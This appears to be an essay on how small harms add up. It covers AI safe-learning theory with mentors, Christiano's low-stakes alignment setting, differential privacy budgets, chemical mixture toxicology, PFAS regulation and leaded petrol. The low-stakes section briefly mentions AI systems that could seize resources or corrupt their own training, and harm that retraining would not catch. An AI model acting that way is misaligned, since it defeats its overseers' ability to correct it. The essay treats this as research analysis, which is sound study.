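|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 99.997% | practically certain |
| $1/T$ | 63% | 63% |
| $1/T^{3/2}$ | 9.5% | 1.0% |

An agent in the top row would pass the usual test because its risk per step falls from 10% to 1% as the run gets longer, but it is still almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues require the behaviour in the bottom row, where the agent's total risk beyond a mentor's goes to zero. Such an agent has to be more careful at every step of a longer run, so its designers need some idea of how many decisions are coming, which the people who sold off the marshes did not have.

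### What a mentor can and can't restore

The mentor is a supervisor, such as a doctor who oversees an AI doctor. When the agent asks for help, the mentor shows it the right action for that situation. The agent never observes the probabilities $\mu_t$, because in real life people learn whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. As the agent learns, the share of steps on which it asks for help should go to zero.

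In general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor for help on only a vanishing share of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any such agent, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value. On these problems, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, while the mentor never does. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two answers is right, and knowing the right answer in one section doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that seldom asks therefore has to guess in most sections.

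Each risk can be small even when the agent is very unlikely to survive. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes a million steps, divided equally into 10,000 sections, and asks the mentor 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. If the construction's sensitivity constant ($L$ below) is 1, each step taken on a wrong guess has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and half that on average. The agent's chance of surviving all million steps is then about one in 77,000. A rule that banned any action with a risk above one in 10,000 would not have blocked any of these steps.

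To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that lessons carry over between similar situations. In symbols, if $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Using the mentor's advice for a similar situation $x'$ costs at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two. The impossibility result holds even under this assumption, so they add another, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that isn't too complicated. (Technically the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations also arrive in a sufficiently spread-out way. Both are standard measures of how intricate a pattern a class of rules can fit.)

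The agent follows an ordinary learning method most of the time and asks for help whenever a situation is too far from any it has asked about before. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help keeps the harm from each mistake small. Together they make both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

These rates depend on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, over $T$ steps the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million steps in one dimension, that gives an extra risk of 1% and 100,000 questions. In ten dimensions it gives 52% and 720,000 questions, so the agent would ask on nearly three steps out of four and the extra risk would still be large. Real situations have far more than ten dimensions,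 though a good description of them might not need many.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the method to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. They acknowledge that it isn't ready for use, partly because it needs a perfect way of telling when a situation is unfamiliar, which nobody has. They also note that if the agent minimises the sum of its losses instead of maximising the product, the goal can be read as limiting the "total amount of irreversible damage". The same method keeps that sum close to the mentor's, so this is one of the few AI safety results that apply directly to harm that builds up.

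The agent's regret is always measured against the mentor, so if the mentor's own habits do slow damage, the agent can copy them faithfully and have no regret at all. A surgeon can show an AI surgeon where to cut because earlier surgeons saw what happened to their patients, but nobody has yet seen the results of an AI system advising a billion people for thirty years, so nobody can demonstrate the right way to do it. The assumption that what is safe in one situation is safe in similar ones is also doubtful near a threshold. A lake at 7.9 units and one at 8.1 look nearly identical, but advice that was safe for the first ruins the second. Plaut and colleagues consider a similar worry about spots on an X-ray that become dangerous above 3 mm. They reply that a good description of the situation would place the two cases far apart, which is right, but whoever writes the description has to know where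 the threshold is.

### Low stakes and late corrections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested working first on the case where no small group of decisions matters much. In this "low-stakes" setting, when an AI system starts to behave badly, people retrain it on the new data and its behaviour improves before anything irreversible happens. Only average performance over a long period counts. The setting excludes systems that can quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

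Christiano states the aim as a bound. Over $T$ decisions, the system's total loss, compared with a system that is aligned with what people want, should be of order

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, counting all its later effects and assuming every later decision is good. The delay $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before people can retrain the system on the data from a given decision. Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks over time.

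Suppose $\rho = 1$, $T = 10{,}000$ and the hidden constant is 1. The system can then lose at most 10,000 units. If people retrain it after every decision, so that $k = 1$, the bound is 100 units, or 1% of that maximum. If $k = 1{,}000$, the bound is 100,000 units, ten times the maximum. The bound is uninformative once $k$ reaches $\sqrt{T}$, which here is 100. With $k = 1{,}000$, it takes more than a million decisions for the bound to fall below the maximum possible loss, and ten billion for it to fall to 1% of that loss.

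An empty bound doesn't mean that the losses will be large. For well-behaved (convex) problems, some learning methods have losses that grow only like $\rho\sqrt{kT}$, which would be about 3,200 units with $k = 1{,}000$. That is a great improvement, but still nearly a third of everything at stake.

The larger problem is that $k$ measures only how long retraining takes once the data are in, not how long the harm takes to show. Christiano first assumes that people can compute the value of each decision exactly, then concedes that they can't, partly because some of the relevant facts won't be known for years. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and is retrained every night, so that $k$ is 10,000. If its harm becomes visible only after five years, about 18 million decisions pass before anyone could correct the first one. Faster retraining would barely change that number. The decisions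 made during the feedback delay have to be added to $k$, and for slow harms they make up nearly all of the total.

Thresholds cause a different difficulty because $\rho$ includes later effects. The act that pushes the lake past 8 units does a great deal of harm even if every later decision is perfect, so the stakes of that act aren't low.

Christiano thought AI could do huge damage even in the low-stakes setting if people couldn't understand what it was doing. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days. The situation there could still get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", and retraining would not correct them because people would not recognise any of them as a mistake.

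### Differential privacy and the sum of small losses

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about a person from statistics that include that person's data. A program adds random noise to each answer. It satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible answers,

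$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S],$$

where $M$ is the noisy procedure. One person's data can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that factor is about 1.1, at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000.

Suppose a phone reports one private yes-or-no fact but flips the answer with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it flips the answer 47.5% of the time, so a single report reveals almost nothing. If the phone reports the same fact 100 times, flipping independently each time, a majority vote of the reports is right about 69% of the time. After 10,000 reports it is practically always right.

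Composition theorems in differential privacy bound the total privacy loss from many answers. Under basic composition, the losses add. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, explains that asking the same question twice at $\varepsilon = 1$ amounts to asking once at $\varepsilon = 2$. A hundred queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ therefore have a total loss of at most 10. This bound holds whether or not the queries are independent, and whatever else an attacker knows.

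The sum is pessimistic, because it allows for a case in which the noise in all 100 answers happens to give the person away. Advanced composition ignores such flukes, up to a small probability $\delta'$. For $m$ queries at $\varepsilon$ each, the total is then at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta')} + m\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

With $m = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 10^{-6}$, this gives $5.26 + 1.05$, or about 6.3, compared with 10 under basic composition. A designer who wants to keep the total at 1 over 100 queries can allow 0.01 per query under basic composition, or about 0.018 under advanced composition.

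Here the limit on each query follows from a limit on the total, called the privacy budget. Once the budget is used up, queries must stop. The three AI schemes have no equivalent of this stopping rule.

### Apple's budget that renewed every day

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy to collect data from its customers' devices. Each device would add noise to the data before sending it, so that customers would not need to trust Apple with their raw data. Apple did not publish its values of $\varepsilon$, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found them by reverse-engineering the software in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*.

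Every emoji or new word that left the device had an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or 2, and the code would not accept a higher value. But the software allowed several items a day: two new words at $\varepsilon = 2$, ten "deep links" into apps at 1, and one emoji and one search hint at 1 each, for a total of 16. The allowance renewed every day and any unused part rolled over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then use 20 days' allowance within two days. Tang and colleagues noted that deep links did not seem to work on the Mac yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On the iPhone software they examined, it was 14. Even at 6 a day, the worst-case total passes 2,000 within a year, which is too high a bound to guarantee anything.

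Apple has since disclosed much more about each contribution. Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview from the iOS 11 period, lists an $\varepsilon$ of 4 for most features and 2 for health data types, with one or two contributions a day. If each listed feature has its own allowance, these add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 38 a day, more than double the old maximum. The overview sets no lifetime limit, and Access Now concluded that privacy loss as measured by $\varepsilon$ was still unbounded in the long run.

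Apple can reasonably argue that the summed loss applies only to someone who can link all of a person's reports. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes how the company strips out identifiers, discards internet addresses on arrival and breaks any association between records. If Apple does all this, nobody can take the majority vote described above, and the real loss is far below the worst case. But people must then trust Apple to handle the data properly after they arrive, and adding noise on the device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

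A later system reduces the need for trust. Apple used it to learn which kinds of photos people take at popular places, for features in iOS 16 and 17. Each device adds noise to its report and splits it into two encrypted shares, each meaningless alone. Two separate parts of the server add up the shares and release only totals from groups of 150,000 devices. As long as no one holds both keys, no one can read a single device's report. However, Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* gives the guarantee for only one set of statistics at a time and lists accounting across several sets as a next step.

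Apple has since extended differential privacy to Genmoji, its feature for generating custom emoji, and has announced the same for image generation, writing tools and several other AI features. In describing this work, Apple explains that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it, but gives no $\varepsilon$, daily cap or lifetime total. Each contribution is probably safer than it was in 2017, but nobody outside Apple can calculate the combined privacy loss.

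### What a running total needs

Differential privacy can limit total harm because it measures harm in a single unit. A privacy loss of 0.1 means the same thing whether it comes from an emoji or a health record, and losses can be added without a hidden interaction making the sum too low. Acres would be nearly as good a unit for the loss of marsh. Deaths from wrong doses are also an obvious unit, though they are hard to find. It is much less clear what to count for a decline in public knowledge, and a poor unit is dangerous because people will protect whatever is counted.

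A unit of privacy loss is useful only if a ledger covers everyone who contributes to the loss. Access Now stresses that a system has to track who asks for what data. Tracking within one system can still miss losses that occur elsewhere. If two companies hold data on the same person and each keeps to a privacy budget of 10, the person's total loss can reach 20 without either company's ledger showing a breach.

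Finally, someone must be able to refuse requests that would exceed the budget. Access Now argues that a privacy budget is meaningful only if it is permanent, so that those who have used it up can never query the same data again. Apple set its own budget and also wanted the data. Tang and colleagues found that a test version of iOS 11 had raised the permitted daily loss by at least 29, and no one outside the company had been in a position to object. Even an independent body finds it hard to refuse, because the request that exceeds the budget is no worse than the earlier ones, and the person making it can fairly ask why those were all approved.

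## Chemical mixtures in which every dose is below its safe level

Regulators usually judge chemicals one at a time and set a safe dose for each, although people take in many at once through food, water, air and household products. A safe dose is a limit applied to each decision separately, and researchers can test it more directly than most limits of this kind. They mix several chemicals, keep each below its safe dose, and measure the mixture's effects.

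### Where safe doses come from

Toxicologists give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and leave one group untreated. The highest dose at which the treated animals do not differ significantly from the untreated ones is the no-observed-effect level. For a concentration in water or a test dish, the term is no-observed-effect concentration (NOEC). Regulators divide the no-observed-effect level by an uncertainty factor, commonly 100. This is a factor of ten in case people are more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by another ten because some people are more sensitive than others.

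If the no-observed-effect level is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the safe dose is 0.1 milligrams. The hazard quotient is the actual dose divided by the safe dose, so someone who takes in 0.03 milligrams has a hazard quotient of 0.3.

"No observed effect" can mean that the study was too small to detect one. A dose that harms 3% of animals will harm none in a group of 50 about 22% of the time. Even five sick animals out of 50, against none in an untreated group of the same size, narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance ($p = 0.056$ on a two-sided Fisher's exact test). Researchers could therefore record a dose that harms one animal in ten as having no observed effect. Dividing the dose by 100 gives considerable protection against this error, but regulators chose that factor for single chemicals.

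### Eight weak oestrogens in yeast

Much of the evidence on mixtures comes from oestrogenic chemicals, which imitate the female sex hormone oestrogen. Early research concentrated on synergy, a joint effect greater than expected from the separate contributions. In 1996 researchers reported very strong synergy between pairs of oestrogenic pesticides, then withdrew the results because of problems reproducing them. *Approaches to assessing combination effects of oestrogenic environmental pollutants* pointed out that much of this work had ignored established methods for analysing mixtures. It also gave a model calculation in which weak oestrogens could have a significant effect together even when each was below the level at which it had an effect alone.

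Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested this idea with eight chemicals, including bisphenol A, parabens and genistein, which is found in soya. They first measured the effect of each chemical alone on yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogens, then mixed all eight in proportion to potency so that none contributed disproportionately to the result. The mixture had a substantial effect, even though each chemical was well below its NOEC and also below its EC01, the concentration estimated to produce 1% of the maximum effect.

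The mixture also distinguished between two theories of joint action. Dose addition (or concentration addition) treats the chemicals as stronger and weaker versions of one substance. If $d_i$ is the dose of chemical $i$ in the mixture and $D_i(x)$ is the dose of it that would produce an effect of size $x$ alone, the mixture produces that effect when

$$\sum_i \frac{d_i}{D_i(x)} = 1.$$

Independent action instead assumes that the chemicals work through unrelated mechanisms. If chemical $i$ alone has an effect $E_i$, as a fraction of the maximum, the joint effect is

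$$1-\prod_i (1-E_i),$$

which is the formula for repeated small chances with effects in place of probabilities. Dose addition predicted the yeast's response very well. Independent action, and a simple sum of the eight effects, clearly underestimated it.

A made-up example shows why the predictions can differ so much. Suppose each chemical has an effect of $d^2/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is its dose as a multiple of the dose that gives half the maximum effect. At $d = 0.1$, one chemical produces about 1% of the maximum. For eight such chemicals, adding the effects gives 7.9% and independent action gives 7.7%. Dose addition gives 39%, because the total dose is 0.8 and the effect rises roughly with the square of the dose when doses are low. If eight bottles with different labels all held the same hormone, 39% would be the right answer. The gap would almost disappear if the effect were proportional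 to the dose.

The choice between independent action and dose addition matters even more if chemicals have true thresholds, doses below which they have no effect at all. When every dose is below its threshold, independent action predicts no joint effect, while dose addition can still predict a large one. Regulators who treat each safe dose as sufficient protection are in effect assuming independent action, and also that effects nobody observed were zero.

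### The hormones already in the body

In yeast experiments reported in *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations*, Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp (2002) found that chemicals below their individual NOECs dramatically increased the action of a natural hormone. The result challenges what they describe as a common argument for dismissing concern about synthetic oestrogens, which is that the body's own hormones are so potent that weak imitations can add little.

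Dose addition makes this less surprising. In the made-up example, suppose natural oestrogen is present at a dose of 0.5 and produces 20% of the maximum effect. One synthetic chemical at 0.1, which would produce 1% alone, raises the effect to 26%, and all eight raise it to 63%. The chemical adds more than it would produce alone because the natural hormone has already brought the body to a steeper part of the curve. A test of one chemical on cells without the hormone would not show this larger effect.

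### From yeast to live animals

Yeast has no liver to break chemicals down and no organs to damage, so a result in yeast might not carry over to animals. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports the same pattern in live fish. Oestrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration with no detectable effect on its own, together had an effect of more than 50%. Dose addition had also held in an earlier experiment with the same chemicals. In another experiment, researchers gave animals vinclozolin and procymidone, two fungicides that block male hormones. Organ weights, hormone levels and gene activity all changed as additivity would predict, with no sign that the chemicals strengthened or weakened each other's effects.

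Kortenkamp, in *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails*, reviewed a decade of research and concluded that dose addition predicts the joint effects of hormone-disrupting chemicals within one category, such as those that imitate oestrogen or those that disrupt the thyroid. This doesn't show that dose addition works for a mixture of an oestrogen, a solvent and a heavy metal. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, tested mixtures of up to 17 oestrogenic chemicals because some studies had found small deviations from dose addition. They found that including chemicals with a different pattern of effects could affect how well dose addition held.

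Testing every mixture is impossible. *State of the evidence 2017* (2017), a review of breast cancer and the environment, cites an estimate that testing every combination of three among 1,000 common synthetic chemicals would take 166 million experiments, at one experiment each. Regulators therefore need a default assumption. For chemicals that act in similar ways, the best-supported one is dose addition, under which individually harmless doses can be harmful together even without synergy.

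### A hazard index of 3

The usual way to apply dose addition is the hazard index, which is the sum of the hazard quotients. If someone is exposed to ten substances that act on the same organ, each at 0.3 of its safe dose, the index is

$$10 \times 0.3 = 3.$$

Each of the ten substances is well below its own safe level, but the mixture is equivalent to three times the safe dose of one. If five of the substances act only on the liver and the other five only on the thyroid, a regulator would calculate a separate index for each organ. Each index would be 1.5, which is still above 1.

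An index of 3 does not mean that people will fall ill, because with an uncertainty factor of 100, the combined dose is only 3% of the level at which the animals showed no effect. The yeast experiment is also further from everyday regulation than its title suggests, because its benchmark was the no-effect concentration itself, not a legal limit set a hundred times lower. Eight chemicals, each at its legal safe dose, would together amount to 8% of one no-effect level.

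But the factor of 100 was meant to cover differences in sensitivity, and some people may need all of it. If someone is 100 times as sensitive as the laboratory animals, the safe dose is already that person's no-effect level, and an index of 3 is three times that level. The experiment showed that doses without an observed effect can add up to one with a clear effect. It cannot show whether legal limits fail in practice, because its mixture was deliberately balanced and the answer depends on how many similar substances people actually take in and at what doses.

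### One cup for many pesticides

US regulators were among the first to limit the combined risk from several chemicals. A 1996 law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider the cumulative effects of pesticides that share a common mechanism of toxicity. One such group is the organophosphates, which all block an enzyme that nerves need. The EPA described the total acceptable risk as a "risk cup". Each use of a pesticide fills part of the cup, which can overflow even when each pesticide is within its own limit.

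The cup works much like a privacy budget, measured in fractions of a safe dose, and has similar weaknesses. Pesticides that damage the same organ through different mechanisms can be counted in separate cups. Once a cup is full, someone has to refuse the next application or make existing users cut back.

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has no general equivalent because it focuses on individual substances. Officials have discussed closing this gap with a mixture assessment factor, which in its simplest form would divide every safe level by the same extra number. With a factor of 10, each of the ten substances in the example could reach only 0.1 of its current safe dose, and the index could not exceed 1. With a factor of 5, it could reach 2. Regulators would need to know roughly how many substances occur together but not which ones, so the method would be easy to apply but imprecise.

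Critics object that a few substances usually account for most of a mixture's risk, which would make a general factor overcautious. Suppose one substance is at 0.9 of its safe dose and nine others are at 0.02 each. The hazard index is 1.08, so cutting the first substance to 0.82 would bring it down to 1. A factor of 10 would require cutting that substance to 0.1, while leaving the other nine alone. Toxicologists measure this dominance by dividing the hazard index by the largest single quotient, which gives 1.2 here and 10 when all ten substances contribute equally.

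One chemical can cause most of a real mixture's effect. *Concentration Addition, Independent Action and Generalized Concentration Addition Models* describes a test of one mixture on human cells that make hormones. The fungicide prochloraz alone raised the hormone progesterone to as much as 22 times its normal level. Another component lowered it, and ten had no effect. The full mixture raised it to less than eight times normal, and needed a much higher total concentration than prochloraz alone to reach half its maximum effect. For this hormone, limiting prochloraz would have prevented nearly all of the increase.

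The objection is a good argument against applying one large factor to everything, but it does not justify ignoring mixtures. A regulator has to add up the risks to find out which substance contributes most, and that substance may be within its own limit, as the one at 0.9 is. The main contributor may also differ by place or organ.

To try to meet this objection, a team of scientists more recently called for a "mixture allocation factor" in *Science*. The European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) publicised their paper that August. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) explains that this approach adapts the EPA's cup, dividing an acceptable total risk among substances according to how much each contributes. This is fairer than a single factor, but regulators would need much better data on what people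 and wildlife are exposed to.

EU law requires neither version. In April 2026 a European Parliament committee announced that the Commission would not go ahead with a comprehensive revision of REACH. According to Lorusso, technical amendments to the law's annexes are still possible and could introduce a mixture factor, but nobody has committed to one.

### Chemicals that stay

A hazard index adds up doses at one time, so it can look reassuring for years while a chemical that does not break down builds up in soil, water and living things. This buildup happens even when yearly emissions stay the same.

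REACH deals with this through a category for "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" substances, which break down very slowly and build up in living things. Regulators can list such a substance as being of very high concern without showing that it is toxic. The reasoning is close to a survivability criterion, because if somebody discovers in thirty years that the substance is harmful, stopping production will not remove what is already in the environment. OpenAI's framework for AI risks, by contrast, requires a plausible path to severe harm even when the harm would be irremediable.

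Persistence is not harmful in itself. Glass, for example, lasts for centuries without poisoning anyone. Makers of fluoropolymers, solid plastics used in products from non-stick pans to medical implants, argue that their materials are durable because they react with so little. The persistence criterion is a way to avoid an irreversible mistake, but it will also restrict some useful and harmless substances.

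Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are the best-known persistent chemicals. Their carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong that the chemicals break down extremely slowly, which is why they are called "forever chemicals". The European Court of Auditors (2026), in *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")*, estimates that about 10,000 PFAS exist, of which more than 1,400 are manufactured and used, in products such as rainwear, cookware, firefighting foam and semiconductors. Studies have linked PFAS exposure to cancer, reduced fertility and a weaker antibody response.

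Industrial production of PFAS began in the 1940s, but the EU did not start monitoring them in food until 2010, so the feedback delay was more than sixty years. The EU was among the first to act against harmful PFAS, yet the auditors found that many remain unregulated. The limits for food cover only four PFAS, and only in certain foods. A third of member states carry out no checks to enforce the restrictions under chemicals law. Member states mostly comply with the drinking-water limits, one of which applies to the combined concentration of 20 PFAS. That limit is cumulative in a sense, but it applies to drinking water, not to the amount that factories and products release. Halving those releases would only halve the rate at which PFAS accumulate in the environment.

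The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050* reports a European Commission estimate that PFAS contamination would cost the EU about €440 billion by 2050 if it continues at current levels without regulatory action. The total covers damage to health and the environment, and the clean-up of soil and water. The health costs include only a few PFAS that are already regulated, so the true total could be considerably higher.

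### Restricting a whole family at once

If regulators restrict PFAS one at a time, manufacturers can switch to a closely related chemical that nobody has assessed. In 2023 the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden therefore proposed restricting the whole family. AIHA's *European Chemicals Agency Committees Support EU-Wide Regulatory Action on PFAS* (2026) quotes the EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, as calling the proposal the most extensive in EU history. According to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*, the proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, more than the auditors counted in the family.

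Two ECHA committees have now evaluated the proposal. The risk committee finished in March 2026. According to ECHA's (2026) summary, it confirmed concerns about persistence, accumulation in living things, mobility and some health effects, and judged current rules insufficient to control emissions. The committee for socio-economic analysis adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Both committees support a broad restriction, but Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that the risk committee favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses.

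The wider restriction was still not law in early December 2026, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027. Meanwhile, the EU has continued to act on smaller groups of PFAS. Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026) reports that the EU has added one such group, acids with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms, to its list of persistent organic pollutants.

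Exemptions could bring back the original problem. A medical device or a chip factory may have a strong case for continuing to use PFAS, and each may release very little, but the releases will still add to a stock that hardly shrinks. The risk committee recommended requiring any exempt users to manage their emissions and report them to ECHA. Officials could use those reports to calculate the total from exempt uses. To limit that total, they would also need to set a cap and withdraw exemptions once releases reached it.

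## Leaded petrol and small losses across a whole population

Nobody will know the full harm from PFAS for decades. Leaded petrol is an older case of widespread exposure to a lasting pollutant, and researchers have had time to measure much of the damage. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Each car released very little lead, but nearly everyone in the United States breathed it in for about fifty years. It lowered children's intelligence by amounts too small for a parent or doctor to notice.

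### Who had to prove what

In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of General Motors how it would affect public health, since small daily amounts of lead can build up into poisoning (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect.

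By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the additive had died. Ethyl Corporation, the manufacturer, suspended sales, and Cumming called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a doctor working for the industry, promised that Ethyl would stop selling it "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". Alan Loeb, who studied the episode in the 1990s, called this position the Kehoe Rule.

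Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why the rule favoured Ethyl. The company was right to sell leaded petrol if it was harmless, and could go on selling it even if it was harmful until somebody proved the harm. For a slow poison, that proof would take many years of exposure, and the public carried all the risk.

A New York doctor at the conference proposed the opposite rule, under which Ethyl would have to withhold the product until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Taken literally, nobody could meet that standard, because nobody can prove that a substance does no harm at all. A workable middle course was to allow sales while independent scientists watched for harm, and Cumming's expert committee recommended roughly this in January 1926. After a seven-month study of 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory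 workers, the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that wider use might eventually cause less obvious chronic disease and insisted that the research continue.

The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry. Needleman and Gee report that for the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all studies of the additive. The industry also built Kehoe a laboratory and paid all but one dollar a year of his university salary. Critics therefore had to prove the additive was dangerous without any data, while the companies that held the data had little reason to look for harm.

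The government recommended one limit in 1926, of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, and Ethyl quickly agreed. This was a per-decision bound, since it restricted the lead in each gallon but not the number of gallons. By the early 1950s, making the additive used more than 100,000 tons of lead a year. Nriagu puts the American figure for the early 1970s above 270,000 tons.

### A threshold that nobody had tested

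Kehoe was confident because he assumed that lead did no harm below a certain threshold. He put this threshold at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for young children, because he had not seen lead poisoning below that level. By "poisoning" he meant obvious illness, so lower doses could do a great deal of damage without counting as evidence against his threshold.

Kehoe also pointed out that when volunteers took in lead, their bodies usually came to excrete as much as they absorbed. But a steady level may still be harmful, as in the imaginary lake. Because he found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and in farmers outside Mexico City, he also concluded that some lead in the body was natural and safe.

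Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, challenged this in 1965. He estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead, and that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural concentration. Kehoe's "unexposed" workers and farmers had been exposed too, so comparing them with more heavily exposed people could show the effect of the extra lead but not the harm both groups shared. Patterson had measured contamination rather than damage to health, so he could argue only that harm below Kehoe's threshold was likely.

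### Teeth, blood and IQ

In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues provided the first strong evidence of such harm. They measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children, because teeth reflect years of exposure and blood mostly reflects recent exposure. Children with more lead in their teeth had IQs about 5 points lower on average, though none had symptoms of lead poisoning. The industry dismissed the difference as insignificant.

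Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from birth or infancy. IQ fell most steeply at the lowest levels of lead:

| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost (95% interval) | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 (2.4–5.3) | 0.51 |
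| 10 to 20 | 1.9 (1.2–2.6) | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) | 0.11 |

These figures come from a logarithmic curve, in which a rise in blood lead from $b_1$ to $b_2$ costs

$$2.70 \times \ln(b_2/b_1)$$

On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points. The linear model that regulators use for radiation, by contrast, gives every unit of dose the same effect. The logarithmic curve cannot hold down to zero, since it would make the loss from the first trace of lead infinite. It describes the range that the researchers observed, in which they found no sign of a threshold.

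Poorer children tend to have more lead in their blood and also face other disadvantages that lower IQ scores. The researchers adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of care at home, which reduced the estimated effect of lead by about 42%. If they measured those factors imperfectly, some of the remaining effect could still be due to poverty.

Claire Ernhart, who had contributed data from Cleveland, withdrew as an author over such concerns. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that only 103 children had never had a blood lead level of 7.5 µg/dL or more, and that 67% of them came from one study in Rochester, New York. That study had assessed the children's homes when they were two, years before their IQ tests. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that leaving out Rochester changed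 the overall estimate by less than 3%, and that the result for the 103 children held after adjustment for more factors. This defends the overall estimate well, but it is weaker for the least exposed children, because leaving out Rochester would leave only about 34 of them.

Later work supports the main finding but makes the size of the effect less certain. Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty*, note that the 2005 analysis used the wrong type of IQ score and contained a conversion error for one group's blood lead. A 2013 reanalysis by Crump and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect, but Sell and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias because of how it chose the factors to adjust for. They combined 12 studies, including that one, and estimated a loss of about 2.3 to 2.5 IQ points for each unit on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2.7 in 2005. Results varied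 so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find no effect. Less precise studies also tended to find larger effects, which may mean that some small studies with null results were never published. Sell and colleagues excluded studies that did not use a logarithmic scale, so their estimate cannot establish the shape of the curve.

The evidence that lead harms children at blood levels far below Kehoe's threshold of 80 µg/dL is very strong, particularly since experiments on rodents and monkeys also found harm. The size of the effect below about 5 µg/dL is much less certain.

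### What five points do to a population

IQ tests are scaled to give a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 2.3% of people score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. If everyone loses 5 points, that share rises to 4.8%, which puts an extra 2.5 million people below 70 in a population of 100 million. The share above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%.

Few of these people could show that lead had harmed them, because nobody knows what a particular child would have scored without it. If the average loss was 5 points, slightly more than half of those who scored below 70 would have scored above 70 without lead. If it was 4 points, the share would be about 45%. In that case, a court that asked whether lead had more likely than not caused a given child's disability might reject every claim, even though lead had caused nearly half the cases.

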